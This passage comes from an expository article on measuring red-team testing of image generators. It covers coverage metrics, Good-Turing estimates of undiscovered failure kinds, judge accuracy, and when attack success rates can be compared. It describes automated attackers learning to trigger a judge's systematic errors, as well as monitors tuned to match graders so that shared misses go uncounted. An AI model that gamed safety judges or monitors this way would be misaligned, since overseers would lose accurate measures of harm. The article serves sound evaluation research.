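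Researchers more often measure what goes into these models or what comes out. *M³-Test* counts combinations of altered pictures and questions. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how the share of prompts with at least one success grows as the generator makes more pictures per prompt. It studies whether generators follow instructions, but the method would also suit red-teaming. An average of 2 percent forbidden pictures could mean that one prompt in fifty produces a forbidden picture every time, or that every prompt produces one 2 percent of the time. After 50 pictures per prompt, 2 percent of the prompts will have produced at least one forbidden picture in the first case and about 64 percent in the second.

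### Many attributes in one picture

A finished picture has many attributes that an auditor could check. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a picture shows several people, and an auditor could examine each person's clothing, the culture it suggests and whether it fits the person's profession. An audit of 30 pictures may therefore include every picture but check only a few of the attributes that matter.

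This is a particular problem in bias audits. According to *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026), most existing studies of gender bias predict the gender of generated faces or compare images by their embeddings, and others measure how the images affect a later task. But bias can also appear in the objects, background and composition. For example, an audit that counted faces would find no imbalance if a generator drew equal numbers of male and female doctors but always put the man in front with the patient and the woman behind with a clipboard.

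Luna and colleagues propose a standard card on which auditors record the intended use, the harms they considered, the measures they chose and why. The right list of attributes depends on the use. Pictures of suspects for a police investigation need closer checks than pictures for a game, even if the same generator made them.

Huang and colleagues built a tool that suggests attributes to check. An image-interpreting model lists the objects in each picture, their attributes and how the objects relate. The tool combines these lists into a diagram called a scene graph, which auditors can use as a checklist. In a preliminary study, five auditors examined sets of 30 pictures with and without the graph. With the graph, they noticed oddities they had missed without it, but they always worked without it first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Three auditors found the graph too dense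 to read through.

In a later experiment with 24 people, a version that combined the graph with AI suggestions led participants to explore more prompts, pictures and criteria than they did without guidance. This is good evidence that the tool broadens an audit. The tool can't measure what fraction of a picture's attributes an audit has covered, because nobody has a complete list of them. The model that builds the graph can also miss things, and one auditor estimated that such models were right about 90 percent of the time.

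### One test set, four scores

Suppose an image product has ten harm categories, five languages, four styles and three channels. One team writes 60 prompts for each harm category, 600 in total, all of them typed English requests for photographs. A second team runs only 50 tests, chosen so that every pair of values from different dimensions appears at least once. Fifty is the minimum because there are 10 × 5 pairs of harm and language, and each test covers only one.

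The first two rows of the table follow from these designs. The other two contain invented but plausible results.

| Measure | 600 similar tests | 50 spread-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories reached | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Pairs of values reached | 33 of 167 (20%) | 167 of 167 (100%) |
| Embedding clusters reached | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Neurons activated | 98% | 95% |

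The first team's coverage ranges from 20 to 100 percent, depending on the measure. The two sets score the same on the taxonomy and almost the same on neuron coverage. The 50 tests score higher on combination coverage, while the 600, whose prompts describe a wider range of scenes, score higher on the embedding measure.

Which set finds more failures depends on how the product fails. If it fails on every Hindi request with an uploaded photograph, only the 50 tests will reveal this. If it produces gore on 2 percent of typed English requests for violent photographs, the 600 tests have 60 independent chances to catch it, which gives them about a 70 percent probability of doing so. The 50 tests include only one English request for violence, so their probability is at most 2 percent.

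The scores also don't show which harms the reviewers looked for in each picture. If the first team checked each of its 600 pictures only for the harm its prompt was meant to produce, it made 600 of the 6,000 possible checks across ten categories, or 10 percent. Reviewers could then have passed a sexual picture because the prompt had asked for violence. Checking every picture for all ten categories would raise the share to 100 percent without new prompts.

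## Estimating what the testing missed

A coverage score cannot reveal a kind of failure that is missing from the team's list, but the team can also look at how often each kind it found has recurred. The team has probably found most of what its method can find if the same few kinds keep recurring, but many more probably remain if most kinds have turned up only once.

Biologists have the same problem with species. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates this question from two others: how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species, and how many species there are in total. For a red team, each kind of failure is a species, and the probability that the next trial shows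 a new kind is called the missing mass.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate missing mass while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose that trials are independent, that each shows at most one kind of failure, and that kind *i* appears in a trial with probability pᵢ. The chance that *n* trials all miss this kind is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. If they do miss it, it adds pᵢ to the chance that the next trial shows something new. Adding up all the kinds gives

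expected missing mass = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Nobody can calculate this sum directly, because the probabilities are unknown. But a team can count f₁, the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. The chance that kind *i* does so is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, since any of the *n* trials could be the one that shows it and the other n − 1 must miss it. Adding up all the kinds and dividing by *n* gives

expected f₁ / n = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

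The two sums differ only in the exponent. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, points out that the share of n + 1 trials that produce a kind seen only once has the same expected value as the missing mass after *n* trials. The Good-Turing estimate leaves out the extra trial and uses f₁ / n. On average this is too high, but by no more than 1/n, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

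This can also be seen without algebra. If a given trial had been run last, it would have revealed a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared in no other trial. The share of such trials is f₁ / n.

### A thousand sessions

Suppose a red team runs 1,000 independent sessions with an image generator and gets a forbidden picture in 40 of them. The team sorts the 40 failures into 25 kinds. Fifteen kinds appear once, five appear twice and five appear three times.

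The Good-Turing estimate is 15 / 1,000, so the next session has about a 1.5 percent chance of showing a new kind of failure. The team can expect to find one after about 67 more sessions. Since 4 percent of sessions produce a failure, about three in eight future failures would be of a new kind.

Fifteen is a small count, so the estimate is imprecise. A common approximation puts the 95 percent range for the rate of new kinds of failure at roughly 0.5 to 2.5 percent. A guarantee that holds however the probabilities are distributed is much weaker. The formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows an error of about 16 percentage points for 1,000 trials at 95 percent confidence. The overall failure rate gives a better limit here, because new kinds of failure can't be more frequent than failures overall. With 40 failures in 1,000 sessions, a true overall rate above about 5.4 percent is unlikely.

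The team may also want to know how many kinds exist. The statistician Anne Chao published a formula for this in 1984, which Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies to software:

estimated number of kinds = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 f₂)

Here S is the number of kinds found and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The example gives 25 + 0.999 × 225 / 10, or about 47, so at least 22 kinds probably remain unseen.

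The formula is easiest to understand if all the kinds are equally rare, each appearing λ times on average in 1,000 sessions. Then for every kind that never appears, about λ kinds appear once and λ²/2 appear twice. If 15 kinds appeared once and five appeared twice, λ is about 0.67 and about 22 kinds never appeared.

Chao's figure is a lower bound because, if some kinds of failure are rarer than others, the testing will have missed more kinds than the formula suggests. It seems likely that some are rarer here, since the team saw five kinds three times each and should have seen only about one kind three times if all were equally rare. The results cannot supply an upper bound, because they would almost certainly look the same if the generator had a thousand more kinds of failure that each occur once in a billion sessions.

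Corbet's question can also be answered, though with less certainty. The Good-Toulmin formula predicts how many new kinds a second batch of 1,000 sessions would find by adding the number of kinds seen an odd number of times and subtracting the number seen an even number of times. This gives 15 − 5 + 5, or 15 new kinds. A formula that Böhme uses gives about 11. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond a doubling of the sample.

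### Software testing as species discovery

Böhme brought these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs. Each input is like an animal an ecologist has caught, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the code and whether it crashes the program.

One of his examples is libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had been taken by exactly one input each. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. A crash would have counted as a new species, so this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance of a crash. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had a single input, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

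He then ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. For four programs, the estimated total number of paths came within 10 percent of its final value in the first 12 hours, while the other two took 48 hours. The final value was also an estimate, since nobody knew the true number. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that earlier evaluations found such estimates tend to be too low.

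One reason an estimate of what testing missed can be too low is that discoveries sometimes come suddenly. In the libjpeg-turbo fuzzing campaign, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 when, around the sixth hour, the fuzzer began to find many more. This can happen when a fuzzer generates a value, such as a file identifier, that lets it reach a new part of the program. A red team that discovers a new class of input might likewise find a dozen new kinds of failure in an afternoon, which it could not have predicted from its earlier counts.

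### Release decisions

A fuzzer's estimate describes what the fuzzer will find next, which may differ greatly from what users encounter. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to trials by people who use software before its release. They point out that ten bugs behind an obscure menu would affect fewer users than one bug on the sign-in screen. If the trials are a sample of real use, the Good-Turing estimate accounts for this, because bugs that users encounter more often also appear more often in the trials.

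The "upper bound" in the paper's title holds only on average. The paper compares the estimate with the true missing mass in a simulated program with 20 equally likely bugs.

| Draws | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was at least as high as the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

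A developer who treated the estimate from 25 draws as a ceiling would have set the ceiling too low 47 percent of the time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest that developers could also calculate a margin for sampling error. That margin seems essential for a decision about release.

Every draw in the simulation produces a bug. To estimate the share of users who will meet a new one, a developer must also count the users who met none. Leaving out the 960 harmless sessions in the red-team example would raise the estimate from 1.5 percent to 37.5 percent, which is the chance that the next failure, rather than the next session, will reveal a new kind of failure.

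The estimate also applies only to the version that people tested. Suppose a bug on the sign-in screen stops 30 percent of users, and testers have seen no other bug. No bug has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Once the developer fixes the sign-in screen, those users may all run into a second bug after signing in. Red teaming is meant to lead to fixes, so red teams would need new trials after each round of them.

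### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from situations that a sample missed to situations that it barely includes. They divide the conditions a machine-learning system may meet into states. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the data:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all states *x* seen fewer than τ times

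A red team could sort requests by type and estimate what share of real requests belong to types it tried fewer than τ times. When τ is 1, this share is the ordinary missing mass. A higher threshold, such as five, suits a team that doesn't consider one attempt enough to test a type.

The researchers used motion-sensor recordings from wearable devices and the records of 275 hospital admissions. In both, about 95 percent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They take the match as a sign that the problem is general. The match is weak evidence, because they chose how finely to divide the sensor data, and a coarser division would have given a lower figure.

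These results use raw frequencies, although the paper's subtitle calls this a Good-Turing framework. A state that never appeared has a raw frequency of zero, so the calculation leaves out unseen states. At a threshold of 1, it would always return zero. The system also does not necessarily fail in poorly sampled states, since a generator may refuse rare requests as reliably as common ones.

### How finely to divide failures

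In a public set of motion recordings, Pal and colleagues first treated each of 14 activities as a state. They then split the activities by sensor tilt, which gave 44 states, and also by movement intensity, which gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose, although the recordings were the same.

The red team's estimate is just as sensitive. Suppose a colleague ignores artistic style and sorts the same 40 failures into 10 broader kinds. Two kinds now appear once, two appear twice, and the other six account for 34 failures. The table also includes the two extremes, a single kind called "failure" and a separate kind for every forbidden picture. The last row uses the version of Chao's formula for when no kind appears exactly twice.

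| Kinds found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next session shows a new kind | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | about 11 |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | 1.5% | about 47 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 4% | about 819 |

The generator is equally dangerous in all four rows, with 4 percent of sessions failing in each. A team could make its testing look thorough by merging kinds of failure until almost none appeared only once.

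A sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if one repair would fix both, since developers want to know how many repairs remain. But the team may not know what caused a failure when it sorts the pictures, so it would need to agree on a written approximation of the rule before testing. People will still apply it inconsistently. Böhme cites a study in which even experts were right only 60 percent of the time when judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

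### Testers who learn

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the chance of each kind of failure stays the same from one trial to the next. Red teamers learn as they go, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

A tester who finds a failure usually tries it again. If the team had reproduced each of its 15 one-off failures and logged the repeats as ordinary sessions, no kind of failure would have appeared only once. The estimate would have dropped from 1.5 percent to zero, even though the team had learned nothing about other kinds of failure.

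Testers told to look for something new may instead abandon each kind as soon as they find it. If the team had found the same 25 kinds in 1,000 sessions but seen each only once, the estimate would have been 2.5 percent and Chao's bound about 325. Böhme says his framework does not apply to tools designed to discover something new with every input. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that public bug archives have a similar flaw, because people tend to report a bug once however many users it affects.

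Research on fuzzers that learn from their own results suggests that estimates of what testing missed can be very wrong. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators "systematically and substantially" understate the risk for such fuzzers. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested three estimators designed for these fuzzers on eight programs. One underestimated the risk by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and the other two overestimated it by a factor of between 10 and 100 on average. There seem to be no comparable measurements for human red teams.

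Sessions run by the same person may also depend on one another, because testers have favourite tricks. In Quaye and colleagues' collection, one participant supplied more than a third of the failures. Eriksson makes the same point about butterflies, noting that members of a species tend to gather in the same places, so it is more plausible to treat each day's catch as independent than each butterfly.

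If ten people ran the 1,000 sessions, the team could treat each person as one trial. If six of them each found at least one kind of failure that nobody else found, the chance that an eleventh tester would find something new is roughly 60 percent. This is compatible with a 1.5 percent chance per session, because each tester runs a hundred sessions.

This calculation counts testers rather than the kinds they found. Lee and Böhme recommend the same for any trial that can show several kinds at once. In their example, one run of a program raised the number of code elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 runs so far gives an impossible probability of more than 1,000 percent. Only three of the runs contained such an element, so the better estimate is 3 percent.

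Even a perfect estimate applies only to the kind of testing that produced it, just as ecologists can't use a net to count insects small enough to pass through it. Red teamers choose different requests than the public does, so they may find a failure in an hour that ordinary users would rarely meet, and overlook one that comes up every day.

### When a red team could use it

The method works best when a fixed procedure chooses the trials at random. A developer could have reviewers look for failures in a random sample of real sessions, with suitable protection for users' privacy, and the result would apply to ordinary use. If an automated attacker instead drew prompts from a fixed source without learning from the answers, the result would apply to that attacker. In both cases, the system being tested must stay the same during the trials.

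Few red teams choose their trials at random, and with good reason, since a tester who follows up a promising result will usually find more failures. A team could let testers explore freely for most of the time and set aside a batch of random trials to estimate what the testing missed. It should report failures from both parts but base the estimate only on the random batch.

For that batch, the team would have to record every trial, including the harmless ones, along with the system version, the tester, the time and how the input was chosen. It would also have to list every kind of failure in each trial and label any attempt to reproduce an earlier result. It should keep the images where the law allows, so that someone else can classify them again. It should record severity separately, because the formulas count a cartoon with too much blood the same as a sexual image of a real person.

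The team can then check the method against its own results. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the unit of sampling, for example from 15 minutes of fuzzing to 60, to see whether the estimated total stays about the same. A red team could do the same by grouping its sessions by day. It could also use the first 500 sessions to predict how many new kinds of failure it will find in the next 500. If the prediction is far off, the team should not publish the estimated total, though it can still report the 25 kinds of failure it found.

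## How an output is judged a failure

An attack success rate depends on both the system being tested and the judge, which is the person, classifier or model that decides whether each picture is forbidden. The red team that counted 40 failures in 1,000 sessions might have counted 10 or 200 in the same sessions with a different judge.

### Precision, recall and agreement

A judge can pass a forbidden picture or flag an acceptable one. Two numbers describe these errors:

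precision = forbidden pictures flagged / all pictures flagged

recall = forbidden pictures flagged / all forbidden pictures

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures, 100 of them forbidden. A judge flags 12 pictures, 8 of which are forbidden, so its precision is 67 percent and its recall is 8 percent. A report based on this judge would give a failure rate of 1.2 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. If the judge saw only a random sample of 50 of these pictures, there is a more than 50 percent chance that it would flag none, although the sample would contain about five forbidden pictures.

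A second judge flags 226 pictures, including 79 of the forbidden ones. Its recall is 79 percent and its precision is 35 percent. Counting every flagged picture as a failure would give a failure rate of 22.6 percent.

Precision also falls as forbidden pictures become rarer. If only 10 of the generator's 1,000 pictures were forbidden, the second judge's precision would be about 5 percent, and wrong flags would outnumber right ones, as in the example of the site that screens adapters. Automated judges therefore need more checking as systems become safer.

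To calculate either number, researchers need correct labels, which usually come from people. Two reviewers who each called a random 10 percent of pictures forbidden would agree on 82 percent of them by luck, so researchers often report a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two reviewers agreed on 91 percent of pictures, Cohen's kappa (κ) would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers, and Fleiss' kappa can handle more.

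### Judges tested on commercial generators

The two invented judges have error rates close to those of real ones. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on an automated red-teaming system of the same name, compared judges with human labels on about 1,300 generated pictures. Members of the research team labelled each picture as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as failures.

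Four of the judges in the table come from earlier red-teaming research. The fifth is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. The researchers gave it written criteria for each harm, which they revised during pilot runs and then froze. Each cell gives the precision and then the recall for nudity, as percentages.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with written criteria | 67 / 70 | 68 / 71 | 56 / 91 |
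| CLIP-NSFW | 25 / 11 | 63 / 57 | 28 / 77 |
| InternVL2 | 35 / 79 | 33 / 95 | 29 / 95 |
| NudeNet | 67 / 8 | 71 / 24 | 17 / 5 |
| Q16 | 27 / 57 | 80 / 19 | 22 / 9 |

The reviewers found 53 explicit pictures among 189 from DALL·E 3. The NudeNet detector caught four of them, compared with 55 percent on Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service. This is probably because stricter services already block the pictures that detectors recognise easily, so those that get through are harder to detect.

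The comparison favours Gemini. The same team wrote Gemini's criteria and supplied the human labels, while the older judges ran at settings from earlier papers. The researchers also chose many of the pictures by Gemini's scores and included extra high-scoring ones, so the sample may contain too few of the violations that Gemini misses. Some results rest on only about 20 explicit pictures. The table is good evidence against relying on NudeNet for these products, but weaker evidence of Gemini's exact recall.

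Even with Gemini as the judge, at least a third of the flagged pictures were false alarms. When people checked the results of RISE's final attack runs, the system's success rate fell from 24.4 to 13.3 percent of prompts on DALL·E 3, from 15.8 to 9.5 percent on Nano Banana 2, and from 5.1 to 3.3 percent on GPT-Image-2. Checking flagged pictures removes false alarms but cannot find violations that the judge missed.

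Judges also need new checks when products change. OpenAI has replaced GPT-Image-2 twice since April, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 4, 2026) announced a version that also makes short animations. A judge tested only on still pictures might miss a violation that depends on movement.

Other studies found that some automated judges do well. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels on 400 randomly chosen pictures. The checkers agreed with the labels on 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 percent of the pictures. But overall agreement can hide poor recall. If a tenth of the pictures are forbidden, a judge that flags nothing agrees with the labels 90 percent of the time.

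Zhu and colleagues gave their automated judge detailed scoring rules for harmful pictures that look ordinary, such as forged records. On 300 pictures, its scores differed from three human raters' average scores by only 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The rules probably improved agreement, since the human raters used them too.

### Disagreement between reviewers

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that people agreed less about some harms than about others. The table shows their agreement alongside Gemini's performance on pictures from DALL·E 3. The range for nudity covers several products.

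| Harm | Reviewers' agreement (Fleiss' κ) | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.46–0.57 | 67% | 70% |
| Self-injury | 0.38 | 48% | 63% |
| Graphic violence | 0.37 | 53% | 84% |
| Suicide | 0.34 | 47% | 37% |
| Hate | 0.24 | 47% | 84% |

A red liquid may look like blood to one reviewer and like paint to another who notices the objects around it. When reviewers disagree this much, some of the judge's apparent errors reflect uncertainty about the right answer. These reviewers had no detailed rules or examples, so clearer instructions might have reduced the disagreement. The two annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached a κ of 0.786, but they only had to choose between safe and unsafe.

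Some disagreement reflects who the reviewers are. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 prompt-and-picture pairs from the Adversarial Nibbler collection. Each pair was rated by 20 to 30 people, sometimes more. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa, partly because the researchers had favoured pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed.

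The differences between groups were modest but could change a verdict. When a Black rater and a White rater scored the same picture, the Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving the higher harm score. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

Rastogi and colleagues also compared these ratings with the majority vote of raters trained in safety policy and with two automatic classifiers. The policy raters and the classifiers each called between 24 and 34 percent of the pairs unsafe, but all three agreed on only 9 percent. All three missed many pictures that the diverse raters considered biased.

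A team therefore has to decide what it wants reviewers to measure. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked annotators to draw on their own values and personal experiences, which is a good way to find out whom a picture might offend. To find out whether a picture breaks its written policy, a developer needs reviewers who apply that policy, and it should expect them to agree with each other more often.

### Attackers that exploit the judge

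An automated attacker usually learns from a judge's scores. If the judge makes a systematic mistake, the attacker can learn to produce pictures that trigger it, and its measured success will rise without any increase in forbidden pictures.

Kharlapenko and colleagues reran earlier attack methods and rescored the resulting pictures with their calibrated judge. One attacker succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts (73.3 percent) according to its own judge, but on only 5 of 75 (6.7 percent) according to Gemini. Another's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero. These were the researchers' best reconstructions of the methods, some of which had no public code, so the original versions might have done better. Imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain the gap between the two scores, though, because both judges scored the same pictures.

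Training attackers with the better judge helped, but only under the conditions used in training. The researchers used an open-weight generator with a moderation filter that blocked pictures scoring above a chosen limit. With a permissive limit of 0.85, two retrained attackers produced violations in 13.0 and 8.3 percent of pictures. When they lowered the limit to 0.05 and left the generator unchanged, both violation rates fell to zero. Training at the strict limit also failed, because the attackers had almost no successes to learn from.

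The RISE system still succeeded on about 3 percent of prompts against the stricter system, as scored by Gemini, while the two older attackers scored zero. A team that had tried only those two would have concluded that the filter stopped everything.

Repeated attempts can also inflate a success rate by giving the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs. If an attacker makes 392 attempts per prompt and counts any flag as a success, the attack will appear to succeed on about 98 percent of prompts even if every output is harmless.

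*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found many false alarms by automated judges in tests of language models. Of 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, human reviewers considered only 1,437 harmful. In one comparison, the attack that seemed most successful, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. The title overstates how unreliable judges are in general, because every response in the study had already triggered one judge, in most cases wrongly. Combining judges did not solve the problem, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

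### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when two attack success rates can show that one system is safer than another. They start from the premise that such a claim is about how often attacks of some kind would succeed in general, not just in the two tests. Each measured rate is an estimate of that general rate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for future patients.

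The general rate is defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each harmful goal, and the conditions they work under. A comparison makes sense only if the two general rates are themselves comparable, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Similarly, researchers would not judge a drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among patients who did not.

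The argument also requires measurement validity, meaning each test accurately measures the intended rate. The prompts must represent the stated goals, and the judge must apply the stated definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates can be meaningfully compared if both conditions hold, and that many published comparisons fail at least one.

Suppose two teams test the same image editor with the same prompts and a perfect judge. Every prompt has a 3 percent chance of producing a forbidden picture on each attempt. The first team tries each prompt once and reports a success rate of about 3 percent. The second tries each prompt 30 times and counts the prompt as a success if any attempt produces a forbidden picture. Its expected rate is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent. Both results are correct, but the difference between them is not evidence that the editor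 has changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. It reported success rates of 89 percent for one attack on a language model and 31 percent for another, but the result for the first attack was selected from 392 responses per request, while the second had only one response per request. In their own experiment, they sent each unaltered request to an older model 50 times, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 specialised attacks scored 88 percent on the same model, although that study used a different judge.

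Counting in different units causes similar confusion. One attacker in the RISE paper succeeded on 52 percent of prompts (17 of 33) as measured with NudeNet, and produced violations in 0.3 percent of pictures (3 of 990) as measured with Gemini. These rates can't be compared directly, because the three pictures could have come from three different prompts, which would be 9 percent of prompts.

A test can lack validity because of its prompts. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about using adult dating apps. A chatbot could answer it without breaking any reasonable policy, but the answer would count as a safety failure.

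It can also fail because of the judge, even if both tests use the same one:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail on half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. On the first system, the judge has a recall of 76 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, so the measured failure rate is 46 percent. On the second, it has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, which gives a measured failure rate of 60 percent.

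NudeNet's error rates on the human-labelled pictures in the RISE study suggest that using it could seriously distort comparisons of image generators. If those rates held generally, and DALL·E 3 and Leonardo.ai both produced forbidden pictures 10 percent of the time, NudeNet would flag about 2 percent of DALL·E 3's pictures and 13 percent of Leonardo.ai's.

Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24 percent of requests to one Claude model and 40 percent to another when scored by a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the success rates were 64 and 36 percent.

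They recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, check that the prompts fit the definition, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system. They exempt red-teaming that aims only to find examples of failure.

### Tracking one system over time

A developer might reply that these standards are too demanding for everyday use. It may only want to know whether its own product is getting better, and a rough measure can show that if its errors stay the same. The formula supports this reply. If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate do not change between versions, then

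change in measured rate = (recall − false-alarm rate) × change in true rate

If the true failure rate fell from 10 to 5 percent, a judge with 70 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would report a fall from 11.5 to about 8.3 percent. Both reported rates are too high, but they correctly show a decrease. A judge with 8 percent recall and a 1.5 percent false-alarm rate would report a fall from about 2.2 to 1.8 percent, which a team could easily mistake for chance.

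OpenAI's two most recent system cards for image tools show why the test has to stay the same. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an automated grader decided by a consensus of ten judgements whether each picture violated policy. It found 685 violations in 3,112 pictures. The safeguards missed 27 of those violations, or 0.9 percent of all the pictures. The later card gives a rate of 1.64 percent for Images 2.0 and 1.09 percent for one of the two new Images 2.5 models.

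In the later card, the new model appears slightly better than Images 2.0, at 1.09 percent against 1.64. The earlier card put Images 2.0 at 0.9 percent, which would make the new model slightly worse. OpenAI does not explain why the figure changed, but the prompts, grader or safeguards may have differed. The comparison within one card is more reliable, though none of its differences in unsafe pictures shown to users was statistically significant. The drop in the rate for sexual content from 2.07 to 0.52 percent could be a change of only three pictures.

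A new version of a generator can change the judge's errors, so failure rates may not be comparable across versions even when the prompts and judge stay the same. If a generator switches from realistic pictures to cartoons, a judge that recognises photographic violence well may miss drawn violence, and the measured failure rate will fall even if the new pictures are just as violent.

The developer can also invalidate the test by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that trains a new version on the test material. A good score then no longer shows how the system handles other requests. Tuning the developer's monitor to agree with the grader can cause a similar problem. Violating pictures that both the monitor and the grader miss are never counted as violations, so the monitor can appear to catch nearly everything.

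Tracking therefore works best between versions with similar outputs, when the prompts, number of attempts, settings and judge are the same and the developer has not trained on the test. For each new version, people should label a fresh random sample, including pictures the judge passed, to check whether the judge's errors have changed. If the developer replaces the judge, it should also run the new one on stored pictures from the old version so that it can tell an improvement in the product from a change in the judge.

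## What a clean result can certify

A test may find no failures because the system rarely fails, or because the test was too small or too unlike real use to catch its failures. Certifying a system means supporting a stated claim about it to a stated standard of evidence. People usually want a clean result to support a claim about real use. A developer might want to say that fewer than one in 10,000 of the pictures its customers request will contain forbidden content.

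Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, names three requirements for a safety claim based on a clean result. The test needs enough trials to detect failures at the rate in question. The trials must resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. The system's safe behaviour must also extend beyond the exact wording tested, since a model can learn to refuse particular phrases but still produce the same harm when the request is reworded. Kaur's examples are text benchmarks for language models. The same arithmetic applies to images, but the failure rates in those examples are assumed, not estimated from any image generator.

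### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and all *n* trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To set a limit with 95 percent confidence, a team finds the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation comes from taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

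With 520 clean trials, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the failure rate, or one failure in 174 trials. (Kaur uses 520 because AdvBench, a popular set of harmful text requests, has that many.) If the true rate were higher than this, the team would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. This does not mean the rate has a 95 percent probability of being lower, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

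This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools. Multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation as a first approximation for language models. The last column of the table applies it to OpenAI's volume, on the generous assumption that all requests resemble those in the test.

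| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Forbidden pictures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
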